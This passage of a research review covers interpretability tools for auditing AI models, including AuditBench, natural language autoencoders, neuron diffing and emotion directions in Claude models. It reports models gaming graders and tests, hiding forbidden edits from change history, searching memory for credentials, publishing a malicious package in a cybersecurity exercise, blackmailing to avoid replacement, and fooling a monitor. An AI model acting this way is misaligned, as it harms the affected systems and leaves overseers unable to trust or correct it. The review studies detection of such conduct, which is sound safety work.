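The three best tools need no access to activations. They helped only when a second model generated varied inputs and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, its success rate stayed at about 35 per cent.

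The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. After the harsher training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest targets, which combined conversations with the harsher training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

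Internal tools greatly improved some audits. When a target model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 runs without internal tools, by supplying the start of the target's reply. No internal tool exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write user messages, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

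The agent often had useful evidence but still failed to guess correctly. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Steering towards honesty made models report flaws they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

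AuditBench therefore tests a tool as used by a particular agent, and a stronger auditor might get more out of internal readings. In other respects the benchmark is easier than a real audit. Every target has a flaw, so the results don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. The flaws may also be unusually easy to read from activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes activations in ways that reveal the subject. A goal that developed gradually during broad training might leave a fainter trace.

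### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders in May 2026, three months after AuditBench. The method uses two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and doesn't require an auditor to choose a concept or write a question.

Let h be an activation from one layer, scaled to length 1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with h inserted in place of one token's vector, and it writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only z. It runs the description through the model's layers up to the one that h came from, and then applies a learned linear map to produce an estimate R(z). Training both copies minimises the average squared error

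L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Suppose h is (0.8, 0.6). If one description leads to the estimate (0.7, 0.5), the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If another leads to (0.8, 0), the error is 0.36. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce this error. The verbalizer outputs separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

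The researchers report the quality of the rebuilding as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Guessing the mean every time would score 0.

Training from plain copies of the model was unstable because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. The team therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

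Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also used the descriptions to change behaviour. In one experiment, a system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This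 is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, at least in this setting. The setting was rather fragile, as the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers used the model through its public interface.

### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit the model with the hidden objective, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the model's activations, and found the choice labelled as a known bias of reward models.

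The verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained information about the invented Oxford paper. Its descriptions may have drawn on that information as well as on the activation. This matters less in practice, since a developer would build the tool from the suspect model anyway. The choice of layer is more worrying, because an auditor who doesn't already know what the flaw is can't easily tell which layer to read. When an autoencoder was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but never the idea of reward models that connected them.

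Simple text search worked very well when the agent used it on the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder was close to a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they tended to assume the flaw came from later training and searched that data instead.

### Plausible but false descriptions

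Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Most false claims had some connection to the passage, which makes them harder to spot.

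An auditor can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but can't check a claim that the model is planning something. The study of invented details covers only claims about the passage, so we don't know whether the same rules of thumb work for claims about a model's intentions.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer, and an auditor who read only that token might have wrongly reported a lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the descriptions to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, and found no sign that it had planned to deceive. They then traced which features contributed to the answer, and found that the model had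 worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's output.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents can easily write more than that in one job, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine.

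### Unstated suspicion of a test

Natural language autoencoders have been most informative about evaluation awareness. In one Anthropic test, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not use the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

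To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and described their activations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work at Anthropic, only two met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

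These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, a method that wrongly flagged one token in a thousand would count about 5 per cent of transcripts as aware by mistake. If a real suspicion appeared at only 1 per cent of tokens, the sample would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's written output did.

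Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every case. As expected, it also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

The same steering lets an auditor repeat a test while suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.6, the researchers computed the steering direction from two prompts, one stating that the model was being tested and the other a matched control.

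Researchers can use natural language autoencoders to check whether the suppression worked. On three evaluations where Opus 4.6 measurably suspected a test, stronger suppression steadily reduced both its written and unwritten awareness of being tested. Without such a check, good behavior under suppression would be hard to interpret, because the model might be well-behaved or might still suspect a test.

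If a model misbehaves more when its awareness of being tested is suppressed, the auditor needs to compare the increase with the effect of a random direction of the same size. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 ordinary tests and in 8 of 100 with its awareness suppressed. If the random direction produces 7 cases, disturbing the model's activations probably explains most of the increase. If it produces none, the auditor has much better evidence that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test.

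### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

When a developer has an earlier version of a model, an auditor can narrow the search to what has changed. Anthropic compares this to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed instead of all million lines of code.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) makes the comparison neuron by neuron. Each neuron in a layer's small network adds a vector aw to the activation, where w is a fixed vector and a is a number that depends on the text. Researchers have usually interpreted a neuron from the texts that activate it, which can seem unrelated. In the paper's example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password cracker and to one about who wrote a Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, since the program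 is called John the Ripper, so the neuron contributes the same thing to both. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compared these counterparts to look for the neurons behind three kinds of implanted flaw: backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears; emergent misalignment; and subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't mention it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

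Researchers deliberately introduced these flaws through fine-tuning, so the warning about readable traces applies here too. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data made the traces weaker. Comparing two versions of a model also depends on the earlier version being free of the flaw. If a model acquired a tendency to seek power in pretraining, both versions would have it, and an auditor who looked only at the changes could miss it.

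### Concealment by Claude Mythos Preview

Besides studying model organisms, where the answer is known, auditors have to explain misconduct that nobody implanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in which early versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Such cases made up less than 0.001 per cent of interactions in internal testing.

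In one case, the model accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It then reasoned that its answer shouldn't look too accurate. In another case, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Sparse autoencoder features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes.

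The features added little for the estimation question because the model had written down its motive. They are more useful for the hidden edits, where the commands alone might just be careless cleanup. But a concealment feature might respond only to the topic of concealment, as the immorality indicator responded to harmless mentions of a gun. A better test would be to suppress the feature just before the edit and see whether the model leaves the change history alone.

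Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case from the model's training in which internal evidence added more. The instructions for a task prohibited macros, which run a stored series of commands. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output gave no reason for this. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The false label is suspicious on its own, but the descriptions add a motive, which can't be checked against the transcript because it doesn't appear there.

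Anthropic also used features to decide which training transcripts to read. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, an automated process flagged transcripts where features for concepts such as deception scored in the top 1 per cent, then grouped and filtered them. This rule always flags some transcripts, even if the model is entirely honest, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. But it helps auditors find cases they would not have thought to search for.

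### Recklessness in the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

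Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In its first account of what happened, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic largely accepted the model's explanation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on its statements alone.

Much of the evidence for this change came from experiments on the transcript. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in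 about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it attacked about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Internal evidence supported the same conclusion but was much weaker. One tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. Where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. Natural language autoencoders gave a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated. These readings might reflect doubt that the model didn't express. But the systems were real, so a description of a real payment page might reflect only what was on the page. Anthropic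 calls the internal results inconclusive on their own, and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions.

The second incident involved an unreleased research model. Researchers later asked it what it would do if it knew that its target was real. In 210 responses it said it would stop, but then carried on, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Natural language autoencoders gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these. The researchers found no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The contrast is suggestive, but at a rate of 10 in 210, a small comparison group of, say, 15 responses would show no sign nearly half the time.

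Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour could be explained without internal evidence. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further signs that the company was real did not change what it did, but being told that it lacked permission did. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it accessed the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining access was read-only. A direct instruction that access was prohibited reduced the share to zero.

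Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 collected accounts and passwords well beyond what its task allowed, so its conduct fits the definition of power-seeking as a means, even though a search for a hidden desire for power might have found nothing.

The Mythos 5 incident was not easy to detect, even though the model didn't conceal what it was doing. Anthropic later tested a monitor that read both the model's reasoning and its actions. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When it read only the actions, it flagged about half.

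Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its auditors had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Tools that read a model's internals can't make up for a missing test like this, because they need activations from a situation that produces the problem. Comparing training runs gave the best clue to the cause. Anthropic had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), a version of Mythos 5 trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged 2.8, while the released version averaged 4.1.

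## Whether an internal concept predicts action

An auditor who finds an active representation of concealment or power still has to work out what the model is likely to do, and so does a developer who uses that representation to trigger an alarm.

"Predict" can mean three things here. A high score for power-seeking may come just before an agent uses a password it has no right to use. A probe calibrated in one setting, such as staged office jobs, may also rank cases correctly in another, such as a cybersecurity exercise. And a model with a higher average score than another model may take unauthorised access more often. For each of these, a researcher can ask about correlation, causal influence and the usual cause:

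| What the score should predict | Correlation | Causal influence | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next act in an episode | The score is higher before the act than before other acts | Raising or lowering the score changes how often the act follows | In unedited runs, holding the score at its ordinary level prevents the act |
| Behaviour in new situations | A threshold set in one setting separates cases in another | The same edit works in both settings | The same representation leads to the act in both |
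| Differences between models | Models with higher averages misbehave more | Changing the average in training changes the rate | The change in the average accounts for the change in behaviour |

For monitoring, it is enough that a concept's internal representation correlates with the model's actions. Editing requires that changing the representation changes those actions. To explain why an agent took a password, a researcher must show that the representation is what usually causes that action, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

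Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and takes unauthorised access in 50 of them. Its power-seeking score is high in 200 jobs, including 30 of those 50. The agent therefore takes unauthorised access in 15 per cent of high-scoring jobs and 2.5 per cent of low-scoring ones, so the score helps predict the act. But in 170 jobs the concept is active and the agent takes no unauthorised access, perhaps because it read about somebody else's power struggle, or considered using a password and decided against it. In 20 jobs the agent takes the access with a low score, perhaps because it represented only an error message and a way to get around it.

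### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to connect a model's internal concepts with its behavior. It concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause the model to express itself and behave somewhat as an emotional person would. The paper doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

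The researchers had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions to remove what the stories have in common. They also removed the main components along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

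The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. In prompts that differ only in how much of the painkiller Tylenol a user reports taking, the score for "afraid" just before the reply rises with the dose, while the score for "calm" falls. Across eight prompts, scores at the last token before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with scores over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. However, this correlation only compares probe scores with other probe scores, so it isn't an independent test of what the reply was like.

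These representations are mostly local, meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions. A high score for "desperate" may therefore reflect the emotion of the user, someone in a document or the assistant.

To test for an effect on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". The model chose between two activities in each of 4,032 ordered pairs. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess. On the usual version of the scale, the chance of preferring activity i to activity j is

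1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their ratings. The two activities above had ratings of 2,465 and 583.

The score for "blissful" on an activity's tokens correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and the score for "hostile" at −0.74. These figures are inflated because they are the extremes among 171 emotions, but with 64 activities, the strongest of 171 chance correlations would usually be weaker than about 0.4.

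The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering towards "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would now win about 77 per cent of choices with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between the emotion's score and the activity's rating. In the earlier utility experiment, by contrast, steering along the direction that best detected the concept hardly changed behaviour.

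The pushes were large, about half the length of a typical activation, so they are better evidence that these directions can change preferences than that they normally determine them. A model also may not act on the preferences it states. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for Anthropic's system card. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose.

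### Desperation before blackmail and cheating

The study also tested behaviour closer to power-seeking. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a blackmail test much like the one Opus 4.6 passed. The model plays an email assistant, and the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does.

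The score for "desperate" first rose in response to somebody else's desperation, when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again while the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Steering towards "desperate" increased the blackmail rate, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

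Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Pushing the model moderately towards "anger" increased blackmail, but a strong push made it tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail. A developer therefore can't assume that strengthening an emotion will steadily increase a harmful behaviour.

A similar pattern appeared in coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The score for "desperate" rose after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because the test inputs shared a mathematical property. The score fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it.

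The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal these changes. When "calm" was suppressed, the model cheated amid outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Amplifying "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, so a text monitor that looked for agitation would miss those cases. Anthropic suggests tracking desperation or panic as an early warning, partly because the same emotion could precede many kinds of misconduct.

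To judge whether the "desperate" score works as an alarm, a developer would have to compare its peaks in the 22 per cent of runs that ended in blackmail with its peaks in the other 78 per cent. To test whether desperation is the usual cause, the developer would have to hold the score at its ordinary level and measure how often the model still resorted to blackmail. Steering towards "calm" comes close to this second test, but it adds something to the activations as well as opposing the desperation.

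*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the results with what emotions do in biological systems and finds mixed evidence. The directions change Claude's output, but they don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation as an emotion does in an animal. That is a reason to be cautious about the word "emotion", although a monitor could use the scores whatever they are called.

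### Positive emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic again found that the score for "desperate" rose before some cases of cheating in Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The score climbed through the failed attempts, dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and spiked when the model doubted that this would work. The scores for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented its final proof, which was wrong.

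In another transcript, a broken tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around the fault, some of them very strange. The score for "desperate" rose gradually, but the model ended by drafting an apology for being unable to answer rather than giving a false answer.

The pattern reversed for destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic took real transcripts, cut them off just before such an action, and had an earlier version of the model continue them many times. Destructive actions became more frequent with steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed", and less frequent with steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as perfectionism and caution.

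Anthropic also compared similar unsteered transcripts and found that positive emotions were more active, and negative emotions less active, before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. This agrees with the steering results, making it more likely that the emotions contribute to destructive actions in ordinary runs. The effect seems to depend on deliberation, since steering towards positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and think, and stopping to think generally made it less likely to go ahead. If so, a text monitor could provide much of the same warning by checking whether the model reasoned before a risky command. Steering an agent towards calm to stop it cheating might also make it delete more files.

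Even a single feature can have opposite effects at different strengths. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched the memory of a running program for credentials it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means.

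Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden act and a negative judgement of it. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad act more frequent, while stronger steering made the model refuse. If natural activity has the same effects, a very high reading could accompany safe behaviour, and a monitor with a single threshold would raise a false alarm. But a negative judgement doesn't always prevent the act. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions while its internal activity indicated that it was aware they were transgressive.

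### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the model may instead represent its situation, including how few options it has left, how likely monitoring is, and whether it can undo an action. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from stories about desperate characters would capture part of the model's representation of running out of options, and the emotion score would be a proxy for the situation.

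Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is its component along the "desperate" direction, and the second is its component along a direction that no emotion covers. Running out of options might produce (3, 1), and hiding a known violation might produce (0, 4). A probe for "desperate" would give 3 in the first situation and 0 in the second, though either situation might lead to misconduct.

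The two hypotheses agree on most of the published results, but they differ on some predictions:

| Test | If functional emotions drive behaviour | If situations drive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion scores while the model hides a violation | A recognisable emotional pattern | Flat or neutral scores, with concealment features active |
| Emotion scores as the model moves from building an exploit to hiding it | Emotional activity in both phases | Emotional activity in the first phase only |
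| Features for cheating during repeated failure | Active after "desperate" rises | Active before or at the same time as "desperate" |
| Steering towards calm | Less misconduct | Possibly a calmer tone with the same misconduct |

Peiris points out that Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports sparse autoencoder features but no emotion scores for the concealment episodes, and emotion scores but no features for the episodes of repeated failure. She proposes applying the missing method to each set. The episode in which the model gave itself extra permissions and then erased the evidence would be especially useful. Descriptions of its activations mentioned growing excitement while it built the exploit, but used purely strategic language while it hid what it had done.

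She also suggests a check that needs no new episodes. The feature for unsafe and risky code has a cosine of about 0.13 with the emotion directions most similar to it, so each accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length. Researchers could do the same calculation for features such as strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

Peiris is right that emotional stories can't be used to separate an emotion from the situation that usually goes with it. Her argument that desperation doesn't cause the model's behaviour is weaker. She argues that if it did, amplifying desperation should make the model visibly desperate, but a desperate person can stay composed. She also writes that steering towards desperation changed the tone of the output but not the outcome. Anthropic reported nearly the opposite, that steering towards desperation increased cheating, in some cases without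 visibly changing the tone. Steering towards "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, as the emotion hypothesis predicts.

She makes a better point about the difference between desperation, which precedes cheating, and positive emotions, which precede destruction. A theory that assigns a new emotion to each kind of misconduct is hard to refute. But a theory that explains each result by the situation is also hard to refute, unless researchers specify the situations beforehand.

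If "desperate" is part of how the model represents running out of options, steering the model along that direction should affect its behaviour under either hypothesis. The practical question is which misconduct the emotion scores would miss. If the scores stayed flat while the model was concealing something, that would be a serious problem for Anthropic's proposal to use them as an early warning, provided the researchers had already checked that the probes work on that kind of text.

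### Beliefs and moves in strategic games

Games make it easier to compare an internal reading with an action, because researchers can calculate the best move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest games, the model and an opponent each chose between two moves over several rounds. The opponent picked its moves with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer.

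A linear probe on activations just before the model's move estimated those probabilities more accurately than the model did when asked. Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate an internal belief, but they don't assume that the model uses it. If b(a′) is the decoded probability that the opponent will play a′, and u(a, a′) is the payoff from answering with a, the best move maximises

Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

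over the opponent's possible moves. Suppose the decoded probability that the opponent will play A is 0.7. Playing A pays 2 against A and 8 against B, for an expected payoff of 3.8. Playing B pays 6 against A and 3 against B, for 5.1. A model that chooses at random earns 4.45 on average, even though its activations contain enough information to earn 5.1.

Acting on the decoded probabilities would have increased the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's own play closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded probabilities would have closed 96.2 per cent of the rest. Part of the shortfall came from a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best move, but were much less consistent when the best move was B.

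Steering had weak effects. In the two-move games, pushing activations towards a different belief about the opponent shifted play in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in a form of poker, play shifted in the expected direction about as often as expected by chance.

One possible reason is that the probe's direction is only part of a richer representation that governs the move. Sobotka and colleagues accept this, but reply that the accurate estimate is available to the model's later layers either way, and the model doesn't fully use it. They also note that the payoff comparison involves no steering, so it doesn't depend on finding the representation that governs the move.

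This is a good defence of the claim that the models play worse than they could with the information they have, but it is less convincing as evidence that a model holds a belief and then ignores it. In these games, the opponent's strategy is close to a count of its past moves, and a linear predictor using only the information in the prompt nearly matched the probe. The model may have encoded the count without treating it as a belief about the opponent's next move.

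In one version of the study's task, the models had to identify the opponent's type through three steps of reasoning. The type was hardest to decode in this version, yet the larger models chose the best move more often than in the easier versions. They may have worked directly from the past moves and the payoffs. Similarly, an agent might take advantage of weak oversight without any readable belief that nobody is watching.

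### Options a model did not choose

A developer might want to know whether an agent considered using a colleague's password before it asked for access properly. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied a simple version of this problem with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Each prompt described two branching routes with rewards at the end, and the model answered A or B. A probe had to use an activation from just before the answer to identify the second stop on the route the model didn't choose.

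The probe succeeded on both versions of a puzzle in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8 per cent for guessing. A baseline that used simple text features and the model's actual choice succeeded in 19.5 per cent. A monitor couldn't use this baseline before the model chooses, but it is still a fair test of whether the activations add information about the other route.

In a separate analysis, linear probes predicted the choice itself with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. The probes were applied at the last token before a one-letter answer, when the model has little left to compute, so this accuracy is little evidence that probes can detect long-term intentions. But a reading then could still be early enough to block a command.

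In later checks, the original probe often couldn't identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure doesn't show that the model had no representation of the other route. A better probe succeeded on 68.8 per cent of pairs. But only two stops were possible at that point, and a control that identified the stop on the chosen route and then picked the other one succeeded on 81.8 per cent.

Sion redesigned the task to block this shortcut and first checked that the new probe could read information about the chosen route. The probe's accuracy on the unchosen route was 52.1 per cent, where chance is 50. When the relevant rules came earlier in the prompt, accuracy was 70.3 per cent, which could reflect either planning or other ways of processing the rules. The experiments therefore do not establish whether the model represents the route it rejects.

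The same shortcut could make a test of power-seeking misleading. If an agent can only ask for access or take it, a probe that detects the decision to ask can also identify the rejected option by elimination. This result would seem to show that the agent had considered taking access, even if the agent never had.

### From one setting to another

A probe that predicts an act in one kind of episode may fail in another. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples in the training format. In one unfamiliar test, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were worded identically and only the system prompt made one of them deceptive. The best probe scored 0.992 on that test. In role-play scenarios, where the wording of the answers differed, the best score was 0.706.

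Model size may explain part of this drop. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on the same role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, while Bajwa and Poesio used one with 8 billion. But the training format clearly mattered too. The near-perfect results on sleeper agents, whose flaw was implanted, also don't show how well probes transfer.

Steering that changes a model's judgement may also have little effect on its behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model along a direction for high-stakes situations as it read ordinary conversations. The strongest steering changed its judgement of whether a conversation was high-stakes by 1.34 times the normal difference between low- and high-stakes examples. When the model wrote replies under the same steering, a judge's rating of how strongly they showed the concept rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 10.

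### Differences between models

The best evidence that internal concepts can predict which models will misbehave comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. They found several features for misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a fine-tuned model would show it.

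Chen and colleagues' persona vectors similarly predicted personality changes after fine-tuning. Both results compare closely related versions of one model, which is easier because a direction is likely to keep much of its meaning between them. Models from different companies have different activation spaces, so a score of 3 in one has no fixed meaning in another. Researchers would have to calibrate a probe for each model before comparing averages. They would also need many models, because with ten, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about 5 per cent of the time.

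The effects of broader training are harder to explain this way. Anthropic compared the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview by having each continue transcripts cut off just before a misaligned act. The final version cheated on tasks and exceeded the user's authorisation more often, but deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Emotion scores were mostly similar in the two versions, although directions for careful thinking were more active in the final one.

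Anthropic had difficulty attributing the changes in behaviour to particular representations. The effect of steering along a feature often changed during training, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and how much its activity had changed. The average score might therefore rise while the behaviour decreased, if later layers had learned to respond differently. Sometimes a simple text search of the training data was more informative, because it found examples in which closely related behaviour had been rewarded.

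### What this means for power-seeking

There is little direct evidence about power-seeking. Zou and colleagues' edits reduced power scores in text adventures by about six points. This shows some causal influence, but only in games where the model picks from a list, and they warned that their indicators might not track intent. In the blackmail test, a model resists replacement, but the evidence concerns desperation. Nobody has shown that a representation of power would have predicted the same choices better.

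Mythos Preview's search for credentials is a more realistic case of power-seeking as a means. After each error, features for persisting after failure, fallback methods and changing approach became active. Another feature, associated with words like "jackpot", became more active as the model got closer to the credentials. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk.

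For an agent like this, persistence after failure might predict unauthorised access better than any concept of power. That would fit the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, where blocking the official route had the largest effect on how often models took shortcuts. But a text monitor can also detect a blocked route and repeated errors from the agent's log.

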